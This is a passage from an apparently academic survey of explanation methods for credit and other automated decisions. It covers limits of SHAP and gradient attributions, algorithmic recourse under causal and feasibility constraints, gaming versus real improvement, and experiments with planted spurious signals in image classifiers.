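The general proof repeats this construction for every feature. The function $f_j$ is chosen to have any desired behaviour near $x$. Suppose the baseline falls outside the neighbourhood with probability $q_j$. Raising $f_j$ by a constant $c$ everywhere outside the neighbourhood then lowers the attribution by $c\,q_j$ and changes nothing near $x$. The right choice of $c$ therefore gives the feature any desired attribution. Doing this for all features shows that every list of attributions is compatible with every kind of local behaviour, so local behaviour cannot be reliably inferred from the attributions alone.

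Because the attribution changes by $c\,q_j$, the trick needs a large shift $c$ when few baseline applicants fall outside the neighbourhood. If only one in a thousand does, changing the attribution by 0.2 takes a shift of 200. The theorem still applies, because it puts no limit on $c$, but real scores have a limited range, so a baseline made up of people very similar to the applicant leaves much less room for a misleading attribution.

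### How often the sign misleads

Because worst cases might be too rare to matter, Bilodeau and colleagues also consider models drawn at random from a simple family. They prove that the attribution for these models has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

A small example shows where a figure like this can come from. Take a score that is 0 at $z = 0$, with slope $a$ to the left of that point and slope $b$ to the right. Draw $a$ and $b$ independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. For a person at $x = 0.5$, with the same baseline as before, the attribution is

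$$\frac{b}{2} - \frac{b - a}{4} = \frac{a + b}{4}.$$

The person needs to know the sign of $b$, the slope at their own position. The attribution has the wrong sign when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs and $a$ is larger in magnitude. Each condition holds half the time, so the attribution is wrong in a quarter of cases. The error comes from $a$, which describes people on the other side of the average and is irrelevant to what this person should do.

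Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training may give models structure that the theory leaves out, so they also tested trained models. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, trained ten neural networks on each, and computed attributions for 20 examples. Using SHAP or Integrated Gradients to infer how the networks behaved near an input was close to random guessing. Methods that use only the area around the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did better.

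The experiments are fairly strong evidence that the theorem doesn't only concern unusual models. Nobody designed these networks to have misleading attributions, and ordinary training did not remove the problem. But the experiments don't establish how serious the problem is for any particular lender. They tested neural networks, whereas a lender may use a scorecard with a few weights or a forest of shallow trees. The questions were also local by design, which favours local methods over attributions measured from a baseline.

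### Querying the model directly

Someone who can run the model can find out how the score responds to a change by making the change and checking the score, without using an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach. They suggest first stating the question precisely, then evaluating the model at many points in the relevant neighbourhood and answering from the results.

Their guarantee (Theorem 5.1) depends on the score not changing too fast. Suppose that somewhere in the neighbourhood there is a point that settles the question with a margin of $\varepsilon$, such as a set of small changes that raises the score by $\varepsilon$ more than the applicant needs. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then all points within $\varepsilon / L$ of it settle the question too. With $p$ features and a neighbourhood of width $\delta$ in each, these points fill a share

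$$\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p$$

of the neighbourhood. The chance that $n$ random queries all miss them is 1 minus this share, raised to the power $n$. More queries therefore push the error towards zero, which no amount of thought about a SHAP value can do.

The number of queries needed rises quickly with the number of features changed together. If the fraction in brackets is 0.4, the share for ten features is $0.4^{10}$, or about one point in 9,500, and it takes roughly 20,000 queries to have an 88% chance of hitting one. For a question about one feature with the others held fixed, the share is 0.4, and five queries give a 92% chance. Most questions about reliance are of this second kind.

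Twenty thousand evaluations take little time on a typical credit model. Computing SHAP directly from its formula is not obviously faster, since ten features have 1,024 subsets, and a baseline of only 20 people already brings the total to about 20,000 evaluations. Practical software uses shortcuts. Access is the harder problem, because a refused applicant usually can't query the model as a lender or regulator can.

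### How simple a model has to be

The model $g$ in the example has a sudden drop far from the applicant, and it is natural to think that a smoother model would be safe. This is not so. Keep $x = 0.1$ and the even baseline from −1 to 1, and let

$$k(z) = -\frac{|z|}{4}.$$

This score peaks at the average and falls gently on either side. It is −0.025 at $x$ and averages −0.125 over the baseline, so the attribution is 0.1. The attribution for $f(z) = z$ is also 0.1, even though $f$ is increasing at $x$ and $k$ is decreasing. A score could easily depend on a feature such as the number of credit cards in the way $k$ does, if a moderate number is best. Someone slightly above the best number would get a positive attribution because most people are much further from it, and might take this as a reason to open another account.

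The slope of $k$ is also never more than a quarter of the slope of $f$, so Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast the score can change, doesn't rule out the problem. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) likewise argues that Lipschitz continuity is not enough to make SHAP reliable.

What does help is for the model to be nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a model with continuous second derivatives, and a single reference input $r$. They assume that the attribution method is complete, that it gives zero to features with no effect, that the attributions of a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions, and that a small change to the model's outputs changes the attributions only a little. Then

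$$\Phi(x) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - r) + \text{remainder}, \qquad \|\text{remainder}\| \le \frac{L_x\, d\, M}{2}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature, $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, and $L_x$ measures how strongly the attributions at $x$ change when the model changes. For a linear model, $M$ is zero and dividing the attributions by $x - r$ gives the exact gradient, as in the first worked example. When $M$ is small, it gives approximately the gradient.

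Integrated Gradients doesn't meet the last condition, because adding a very fine ripple to a model can change its gradient a lot while hardly changing its outputs. The conclusion still holds for Integrated Gradients, because it averages the gradient between $r$ and $x$, and the gradient is nearly constant there if the curvature is small.

This result supports the objection that trained models may be more regular than the theorem allows for, but only where the curvature is small compared with the slope. The bound also grows with the number of features. A lender could check the curvature of its own model, but an applicant who sees only the attributions cannot tell whether it is small enough.

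### What an explanation can rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, analyse what an applicant can learn from an explanation. At first, the applicant knows only that the model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, for example all decision trees. After seeing the score at $x_0$, the applicant can discard every model in $\mathcal{F}$ that gives a different score there, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. After seeing the explanation, they can also discard every model that would have a different explanation, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

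Now draw a random sample $S$ of other inputs. Each remaining model gives one possible list of scores on the sample. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0,$$

which means there is some chance that the explanation rules out a list of scores that was possible before. This is a low bar. An explanation that fails it leaves the recipient with nothing certain about any other applicant, or about themselves after any change.

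Gradients meet the standard for linear models, because the score and the gradient together determine the whole function. They fail it if the model may also have ripples, however tiny, because a ripple can give the function any slope at $x_0$ without noticeably changing the scores. The results for the other methods follow the same pattern. All these results assume that the data can fall anywhere in the input space, and the result for gradients also assumes that this space is bounded.

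| Explanation | Rules nothing out for | Rules something out for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable models, even with a limit on steepness | Models with limits on both steepness and how fast the gradient changes |
| SHAP (common version) | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual found by an inexact search | Trees of any depth, continuous models | Trees with a known maximum depth |
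| Exact nearest counterfactual | – | All of these models |

The last row is an exception because an exact nearest counterfactual also shows that the lender would have refused every applicant closer to the original one than the counterfactual is. An inexact search finds some changed input that the lender would accept, which reveals the decision only at that point. Practical methods use inexact searches, so Günther and colleagues expect the weaker case to be the usual one.

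SHAP fails to show how changing a feature would change the output, even for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature. SHAP has its clearest meaning for these models, because each attribution is exactly the contribution of the feature's current value minus the feature's average contribution. But an applicant who learns that an income of £30,000 contributes −3 can't tell what £31,000 would contribute, unless they know that the contribution can't change sharply between nearby incomes.

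The negative results in the table hold for any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently complex model can match each explanation by behaving differently in a tiny region around the input being explained.

These theorems cover only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. A person who thinks wildly irregular credit models are unlikely can still reasonably learn something from a SHAP value, and Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future work. They also consider post-hoc explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion is tolerable. An explanation can also count as "informative" without being useful, as when a gradient restricts the model only very close to $x_0$.

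The lender should therefore supply the missing knowledge. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, note that a bank may be unlikely to use a strange decision function, but that the applicant can't assume this. They propose attaching a card to each explanation that states where it remains valid. Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice also holds for any larger amount, and regardless of housing, but only if the applicant does not open a checking account, a condition few people would have guessed from the counterfactual alone.

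### Advice that has to jump

People also expect similar applicants to get similar explanations, but Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that this can conflict with giving good advice.

They treat an attribution as an arrow showing how to change the features. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can get a good enough result by changing their features by at most a distance $\delta$, the arrow points in the direction of such a change. The arrow's length doesn't matter, and any direction that works will do. A method is robust if the arrow varies continuously with the person's features, so that a tiny change in them never makes it jump.

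The conflict appears even for the score $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose a person at $x$ wants to gain at least 1 point and can move a distance of 2. Moving left by 2 gains $4 - 4x$ points, which is enough if $x$ is at most 0.75. By symmetry, moving right is enough if $x$ is at least −0.75. The arrow must therefore point left for everyone below −0.75 and right for everyone above 0.75. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point gets no direction, even though moving either way would work.

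Theorem 3 generalises this. It assumes that a person's gain depends only on their scores before and after, and that some change of score would satisfy them but keeping the same score would not. It also assumes that the possible inputs include a straight line longer than $\delta$ along which people can move. People may be able to change all their features, or be limited to a certain number of features or to certain directions. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

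Fokkema and colleagues also tested image attributions on an automatic check that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. On one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and two other gradient methods all gave every pixel the same value. Changing all pixels equally would leave the contrast as it was, but darkening the background would have got the picture accepted.

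One of their counterexamples is less damaging than it looks, because it relies on the same misreading as the linear example. For the bell-shaped score $e^{-x^2}$ with a reference point of 0, Integrated Gradients gives a negative attribution at every other point. A person far to the right who wants a lower score should move further right, but reading the negative sign as the direction to move would send them left. Dividing the attribution by $x$ gives the correct direction.

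Counterfactuals always provide recourse when it exists, so when recourse and robustness conflict, counterfactuals are not robust. For example, if a lender accepts everyone outside a circle, a person at the centre is equally far from every point on the edge, and people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however similar they are. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the model is continuous, the person faces no constraints and the accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points (Theorem 5). The nearest accepted point is then always unique and shifts smoothly as the person's features change. Linear models have convex accepted regions, but many other models do not.

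Both neighbours may be getting directions that work, so a jump in advice isn't an error in itself. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when the two goals conflict, and they suggest giving people several options instead of one. For the score $x^2$, a person near the middle could be told that both directions work. A small change in $x$ would then at most add or remove an option.

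### Rankings of correlated features

People often read attributions as a ranking of features by importance. If two features are closely correlated, a model can rely on either of them and predict about equally well, and which one it uses may depend on chance in training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can simultaneously match the attributions of whichever model one has, stay the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, and decide the order of every pair.

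They call the last of these properties "complete", but it is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP. The theorem is about a feature's overall importance in a model, such as the average size of its SHAP values over many people. It assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. It orders every pair of features, say with income before savings. It is the same for every model, so it also puts income first for the model in which savings are more important. This contradicts the property that the ranking matches each model's attributions. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer.

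How much this matters depends on how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure involves chance but treats them alike. Each feature then ranks higher half the time when the model is retrained. They state this for any correlated features and give income and debt-to-income ratio as an example, but the proof needs the features to be interchangeable, and those two are not. If income predicts repayment much better than a feature correlated with it, a training procedure that treats both alike may still rank income first every time.

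The evidence that the problem is common comes from a survey of 77 public datasets, in which Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68%. It is harder to predict how uneven the importance of two correlated features becomes. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small trees in sequence, their formula implies that when the correlation is 0.9, the dominant feature should appear in about five times as many splits as the other. In their simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

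Their remedy is to train 25 or more models from different random starting points and average the SHAP values. Interchangeable features then get nearly equal values, and any order that remains is reproducible. This is a sensible way to find out which features matter in a dataset, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, whose application went through one particular model. If that model relies on income and ignores savings, an average that ranks them equally is wrong about the decision the applicant received.

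## Formal analysis of why a counterfactual may be out of reach

A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant which features the lender's model would have accepted, but not how to acquire them. It can be correct even if nobody in the applicant's position could ever have those features. To act on it, the applicant needs a way to acquire them, and the model must still accept them when the applicant reapplies.

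### Limits on how features can change

Nobody can change their birthplace, and people get older but never younger. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, express such limits as sets. An action $a$ lists the change to each feature, and the action set $A(x)$ contains every action that a person with features $x$ can take, including doing nothing. The reachable set contains every point that these actions lead to:

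$$R(x) = \{x + a : a \in A(x)\}.$$

Suppose a lender approves applicants for whom

$$2 \times \text{cards} - 3 \times \text{inquiries} \ge 4,$$

where an inquiry is a record that some lender has checked the person's credit file. An applicant has one card and no inquiries, which gives a score of 2. The nearest counterfactual is two cards and no inquiries, which scores exactly 4, so the advice is to get one more card. But each new card adds an inquiry, and this applicant can get at most two more cards.

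| Action | Cards | Inquiries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Get one card | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Get two cards | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The reachable set contains only these three points, and the lender refuses all of them. Following the advice lowers the applicant's score, because a new card adds 2 to it and the resulting inquiry subtracts 3.

Software that checks each feature separately would miss the problem, since this applicant can have two cards and can have no inquiries. The two are impossible only in combination. Kothari and colleagues list several kinds of limit, some of which apply to single features and some to combinations:

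| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| No change | The number of dependants stays the same |
| One direction only | A repeat applicant cannot become a first-time applicant |
| Coding of categories | Exactly one of "married" and "single" is true |
| Logic | A person without a job works zero hours a week |
| Certain causal effects | Two more years of account history add two years of age |

A method that handles only the first two kinds can recommend impossible changes, and Kothari and colleagues found that widely used software often does so on credit data.

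Recourse verification is a proposed test for fixed refusals that lenders would run before deploying a model. A program lists every action a person could take, starting with the smallest, and then runs the model on each resulting point. If the model accepts any of these points, the person has recourse. If it refuses them all, the refusal is fixed. If the program has to stop before the list is complete and the model has accepted none of the points, the result is inconclusive. The number of points multiplies as features are added, so the program splits the features into groups whose possible changes don't depend on each other. Three groups with ten reachable combinations each give 1,000 points, but the program only has to find 30 combinations. The list does not depend on the model, so a lender can reuse it to compare several models.

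An accurate model can still trap people. Kothari and colleagues illustrate this with 150 made-up applicants:

| Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application, under 60 | 25 | 10 | Accept |
| First application, 60 or over | 25 | 11 | Accept |
| Repeat application, under 60 | 25 | 12 | Accept |
| Repeat application, 60 or over | 15 | 27 | Refuse |

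The 42 people in the last row can never leave it, and 15 of them would repay. Lenders see repayment only from the people they accept, so these 15 also cannot show that the model is wrong about them.

A theorem in the same paper gives a condition that rules this out. A model always offers a person recourse if the share of repayers it wrongly refuses is smaller than the share of all repayers who are in that person's reachable set. This is because a model with no recourse for the person refuses everyone in the set, including those repayers. For the last row, the reachable set holds 15 of the 90 repayers. The most accurate model wrongly refuses exactly 15 of the 90, so the two shares are equal and the guarantee does not apply.

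Verification assumes that features take discrete values, that actions have deterministic effects, and that the list of limits is right. If old inquiries drop off the file and the applicant with one card has time to wait, two cards and no inquiries becomes reachable. Kothari and colleagues recommend using only indisputable limits that apply to everyone. A person who can't get approval under these limits certainly can't get it in practice, but passing the test doesn't show that a person can, because most people face further limits of their own.

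### Features that affect one another

The limits described so far determine which combinations are possible. Features can also change as a side effect of an action, which may help or hinder the applicant.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 8. An applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 1, and this person's savings always equal half of income minus 1. By straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual adds 1.5 to each feature. But an applicant who raises income by 2 gets the extra savings without any further effort:

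| What the applicant does | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises income by 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.75 | 7.25 |
| Raises income by 1.5 and brings savings up to 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Raises income by 1.5 and saves 1.5 more than usual | 5.5 | 3.25 | 8.75 |
| Raises income by 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The last action requires less than the counterfactual but leads to a point slightly further away, at a distance of 2.24 instead of 2.12. A search for the nearest acceptable point will therefore never recommend it.

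Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, replace the search for a nearby destination with a search for a cheap action. They describe the world by a structural causal model, which has one equation per feature. Each equation computes the feature from its causes and a hidden term that stands for everything else about the person. In the example, savings are half of income plus a hidden term. Predicting the result of an action takes three steps:

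1. Work out the hidden terms from the person's present features. With an income of 4 and savings of 1, the hidden term for savings is −1.
2. Replace the equation of the feature that the person acts on. Here, income becomes 6.
3. Recompute the other features. Savings become $6/2 - 1 = 2$.

If $F$ stands for the equations and $F_a$ for the equations after action $a$, the recommended action solves

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\bigl(F_a(F^{-1}(x))\bigr) \ge t,$$

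where $t$ is the approval threshold and $a$ must be an action that the person can take.

Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, a person who makes exactly the changes in a counterfactual reaches it only if the changed features have no effect on other features. Otherwise, the person ends up with a different set of features, which may or may not be good enough. In one of their examples, the change is moving a rice paddy to higher ground for a better yield, but going up 100 metres also lowers the temperature by about one degree, which may cancel the gain. They also prove that the best action in their formulation never requires more effort than one copied from a counterfactual. This follows almost immediately, because the copied action is one of the options searched.

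For one man in the German credit data, the counterfactual required him to be six years older. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing \$800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. Across 50 refused people, actions copied from counterfactuals required more effort on average than those the causal method recommended, by 39% when the model was a logistic regression and 65% when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on causal equations that Karimi and colleagues obtained by fitting linear regressions to the data, and nobody checked whether the advice would have worked for real borrowers.

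When features affect one another, a feature can change even if nobody can act on it directly. A credit score, for instance, may rise when savings rise. The type of action also matters. In the second row of the savings table, the person sets savings to a chosen value and overrides the usual link with income, whereas in the third row the person adds to savings and leaves the link in place. Karimi and colleagues' framework allows both, but someone has to decide which one describes the real action. An insulin injection, for example, adds to the insulin in a patient's blood without switching off the body's own regulation.

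Data recorded over time pose the same difficulty because earlier values affect later ones. If a diabetes patient eats fewer carbohydrates at lunch, all later glucose readings change too. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, argue that a method should therefore make the change, model its effects on later values, and only then check the prediction. Existing methods mostly replace a stretch of the recording with a stretch from another one. In tests on heart and epilepsy recordings, Chukwu and colleagues found the resulting counterfactuals highly sensitive to random noise.

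### When the causal model is unknown or wrong

Lenders rarely know how the features in their files affect one another, and using a wrong causal model can produce worse advice than using none. Suppose the lender in the savings example believes that savings rise with income, but this applicant spends every pay rise. Raising income by 2 then brings the total to only 7, and the lender refuses again. The original counterfactual avoids this problem because anyone with an income of 5.5 and savings of 2.5 gets approval, whatever the causal links, as long as the lender keeps the same model.

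Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an action affects other features, guaranteeing recourse in general requires knowing the true equations, no matter how much data one has or what kind. Their proof uses two causal models that make the same predictions for all observations and experiments but different predictions about what would happen to a particular person.

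A simpler pair of models has the same property. Suppose half of all people pass an exam, whether or not they take a preparatory course. In one world, the course does nothing. In the other, everyone who would have failed without the course passes with it, and everyone who would have passed fails, perhaps because it suits some people and confuses others. A randomised trial would find a pass rate of 50% with and without the course in both worlds. But someone who failed without the course would benefit from taking it only in the second world.

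The paper offers two ways to give good advice without a guarantee. The first considers many possible equations, weights them by how well they fit the data, and recommends an action only if the average predicted score clears the threshold by a safety margin. It assumes that each hidden term is added on and follows a bell curve. The second estimates an action's average effect on people who match the applicant on every feature the action doesn't affect, instead of predicting the applicant's own result. It makes no assumption about the form of the equations, but it tends to recommend more demanding actions because they have to work for a whole group.

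The benefit of averaging over many equations depended heavily on the lender's model. In simulated loan data with seven features, advice from a single fitted linear causal model led to approval for only 19% of people when the lender used logistic regression, but for 94% when it used a random forest. Averaging raised both figures to 100%. With logistic regression, the averaged advice took about 14% more effort to follow than the best possible advice from someone who knew the true equations. Advice based on estimated average effects on similar people led to approval for 93% or 94% with logistic regression, and took about 40% to 50% more effort than the best possible advice.

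Both methods still require the causal graph, which shows which features affect which, and both assume that no hidden factor affects several features at once. In lending, job stability could easily be such a factor. If people with steady jobs tend to have both higher incomes and higher savings, income and savings will be correlated in the data even if a pay rise does not increase savings.

One could try to learn the graph from the data. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines rules written by experts, such as "more education requires a higher age", with a graph that an algorithm infers by testing which features are statistically independent. Such tests cannot always determine the direction of an effect. FCx's use of the graph is also questionable, because training penalises any correlation between features that the graph doesn't directly connect. If education raises skill and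 skill raises income, education and income should be correlated without a direct connection. FCx also applies the expert rules as penalties, which discourage violations but don't rule them out.

### Destinations and paths without precedent

A counterfactual can also describe a kind of person who hardly exists. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a life insurance company that advises a severely disabled applicant to do more sport. A counterfactual may also describe a common situation that is hard to reach, as when a mortgage lender tells people with few skills to double their salaries. Many people earn that much, but few do so without first acquiring skills.

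FACE looks for a chain of real people that leads from the applicant to someone the model accepts. It connects two people in the data if their features are close enough, and gives the connection between $x_i$ and $x_j$ the length

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \cdot \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert,$$

where $\hat p$ estimates how common people are at the point halfway between them. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the best chain to a person whose score is high enough and whose features are common enough. Where $\hat p$ is 0.5, each unit of distance counts as about 0.7, and where it is 0.01, each unit counts as about 4.6. FACE will therefore accept a detour more than six times as long to avoid a nearly empty region.

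Another reason Poyiadzi and colleagues give for avoiding such regions is that a model has few training examples there, so its predictions are less reliable. If it wrongly predicts repayment, the applicant may follow the advice, get the loan and default.

But a counterfactual can be plausible and still be out of reach. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) defines a counterfactual as feasible if it respects the limits on a person's actions and the known causal constraints, and as plausible if it looks realistic among people with favourable outcomes. In the credit card example, having two cards and no inquiries is plausible, since many people got their cards long ago, but the applicant cannot reach it. A counterfactual can also be feasible but implausible, when a person is able to do something that hardly anyone has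 done.

Without further constraints, FACE would make the same mistake in that example as the nearest counterfactual. Many people have one card and no inquiries, many have two cards and no inquiries, and the two groups are close together, so FACE would connect them. The user can supply a rule that forbids certain connections, and Poyiadzi and colleagues call such knowledge essential, so FACE needs the same information about possible actions as the reachable set does. Its paths also link different people at one moment rather than following one person over time. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where a 0 gradually turned into an 8. These tests don't show whether applicants could follow the paths it finds.

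Sabu and colleagues offer the applicant several options instead of one. They start from the distribution $p^+$ of people with favourable outcomes and shift it towards the applicant:

$$\tilde p(x' \mid x) \propto p^+(x')\, \exp\bigl(-\delta \lVert x' - x \rVert_1 - \nu \lVert x' - x \rVert_0\bigr).$$

The first term in the exponent penalises the total size of the changes and the second penalises their number. The method holds unchangeable features fixed, draws samples, and discards those that the model rejects or that break a known causal rule. It then sorts the rest into groups and returns one from each. Returning several options suits people whose circumstances differ in ways the lender can't see. But if nobody has written down the rule that new cards cause inquiries, the method tends to favour an option with two cards and no inquiries, because it is common, close and requires only one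 change.

A density requirement, which keeps counterfactuals close to precedent, can also rule out advice that would have worked. If a lender has rarely served some group, its data will contain few chains for that group to follow, even when good routes exist.

### Gaming and improvement

All the repairs so far aim at approval, so even a completely successful one can recommend gaming, such as taking cough drops to pass a Covid screening. A lender might try to prevent this by designing a model that rewards only real improvement. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure for designing such models must also solve a non-trivial problem of causal inference. In their hiring example, a company that could reliably design such a model would, by doing so, learn whether open-source contributions build skill.

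Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, consider a lender that chooses which counterfactuals to give out, knowing that people will follow them if the effort is worth it. Finding the set that benefits the lender most is computationally hard, but a simple method that adds one explanation at a time provably comes close to the best result. The analysis assumes that a person who changes their features becomes as likely to repay as people who already had those features. This holds for real improvement but not for gaming, so the lender first needs to establish whether changing those features affects repayment.

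König and colleagues leave the model as it is and change the advice. Their method recommends the cheapest action that gives the person a high enough probability $\gamma$ of a good real outcome:

$$\min_a \; \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y = 1 \text{ after } a \mid x) \ge \gamma.$$

It therefore only ever recommends changes to causes of the outcome. Approval is not part of the formula, but it usually follows if the model is accurate. Suppose that, after the action, the model's average score equals the true probability $\gamma$, and let $\eta$ be the share of people it accepts. Accepted people score at most 1 and refused people score at most the threshold $t$, so $\gamma \le \eta + (1 - \eta)t$, which gives

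$$\eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a threshold of 0.5, at least 90% get approval. For advice tailored to one person, the guarantee requires a predictor that also uses the person's earlier features and the action they took.

König and colleagues compared the methods on simulated people whose true causal equations were known. In one simulation, employers predicted programming skill from degrees, experience and activity on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Counterfactuals and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, and almost nobody became more skilled. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. In another simulation, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible. The causal method still led to a good outcome for only about half of the people, because it aimed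 for a predicted probability of 50%.

The method requires more effort from applicants, because improving is harder than gaming the model. König and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that both sides benefit when the recommended action really works. That argument is less convincing when the model is unfair. If a Covid screening refuses someone because of a chance correlation with their country of origin, advice to get vaccinated leaves the unfairness hidden. König and colleagues therefore suggest also showing explanations such as a counterfactual that changes only the country, so that people can contest the decision.

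The method also needs a causal model that includes the real outcome, which is more than Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse requires. Such a model is especially hard to specify when the outcome is vague, as in hiring, where people may disagree about what a good employee is.

### Models that change after people act

Lenders regularly retrain their models, and a new model may reject the same features that the old one accepted, even if nothing in the world has changed. When König and colleagues trained more models of similar accuracy on the same simulated data, those models were unlikely to accept people who had followed counterfactuals or the causal method of Karimi and colleagues. Advice aimed at making people more qualified was almost unaffected, since any accurate model should accept someone who has become qualified.

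The advice can also cause the change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* gives the example of a company that tells rejected programmers to be more active on GitHub. Some programs automatically add code to a profile every day. If many applicants use one, activity stops indicating skill and a retrained model will ignore it, so the applicants gain nothing by following the advice. The paper defines advice as performatively valid if the best retrained model still accepts everything that the old model accepted, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

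It proves that, if no hidden factor affects several of the variables, acting on advice can make that advice stop working in only two ways. One is when the advice recommends changing an effect of the outcome, as in the GitHub example. In a more formal version, a psychiatric hospital decides which patients may spend a day outside, using a general score $c$ and a quick examination $e$ on the day. Higher values mean lower risk. At first, the best rule is to accept patients with $c + e \ge 0$. If refused patients learn to give better answers in the examination, $e$ becomes less informative, and the acceptance rule moves towards $c \ge 0$. Patients with a negative $c$ who followed the advice are then refused again.

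The other way is more surprising because it can affect advice to make a real improvement. Suppose half of all applicants have a degree. Among those with a degree, 55% are qualified and everyone is active on GitHub. Among those without one, 45% are qualified, and all the qualified people and none of the others are active. A company that accepts people who are more likely than not to be qualified will refuse only those with no degree and no activity. It tells them to get a degree, which does make some people qualified.

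These people were refused because they were the least able of those without a degree, and a degree makes only 18% of them qualified. Once they have degrees, they look exactly like the other applicants who have degrees and are active on GitHub. If they make up 20% of the new training data, the share of qualified people in the combined group falls from 55% to 43%, and the retrained model refuses everyone in it, including people who had their degrees all along. An adviser who required each person to have a high chance of becoming qualified would not have recommended the degree, but one who looked only at the average effect of degrees might have.

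The paper identifies two conditions under which advice to change only causes stays valid. In the first, the hidden factors are drawn anew before each decision, as with the weather or the choice of exam questions. In the second, they stay the same but enter the equations in a simple way, such as being added to a weighted sum. If neither condition holds, the company can guarantee that the advice stays valid only by ignoring all effects of the outcome, which may make its predictions much less accurate.

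In experiments on five kinds of simulated data and one dataset on college grades, improvement-focused advice worked as well after the model was retrained as before. Counterfactuals and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues did badly, and on the college data their acceptance rate fell by nearly 80%. However, the experiments made effects easier to change than causes, so these two methods always recommended changing effects. The size of the drop therefore reflects a setting where gaming is easy, and it would be smaller where causes are easier to change. A third of the retraining data also came from people who had followed the advice, which is a high share for a lender whose refused applicants mostly don't reapply.

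A lender can also protect applicants without a causal model by promising to honour its advice until a stated date, even if it retrains the model. This works well when following the advice makes applicants more likely to repay. König and colleagues point out that otherwise the lender has committed itself to accepting people it has no reason to think will repay.

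## Experiments on models with a planted dependence

Researchers can test whether an explanation shows what a model relies on only if they know this from another source, and for an ordinary model they don't. They therefore plant a dependence by adding a signal they chose to the training data and training a model on it. They confirm that the model relies on the signal by adding it to new inputs and checking that the output changes. Then they test whether an explanation identifies the signal.

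Most of these experiments use images, where a planted mark has a known location and it is easy to check whether a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its attribution, highlights that location. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) give an example of the kind of problem people hope to catch with heatmaps. A cancer detector is trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, and the cancer centre stamps the time in a corner of its images. Most stamped images show cancer, so the detector may learn to look for the stamp.

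### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained neural networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from hand radiographs, grading arthritis from knee radiographs, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. The planted signals were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background, and each appeared in only one class. For example, they put the tag on every hand radiograph from the pre-puberty group.

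To confirm the reliance, they took images without the signal that a model had assigned to some other class, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched to the planted class:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\bigl(\text{planted class with the signal} \mid \text{another class without it}\bigr).$$

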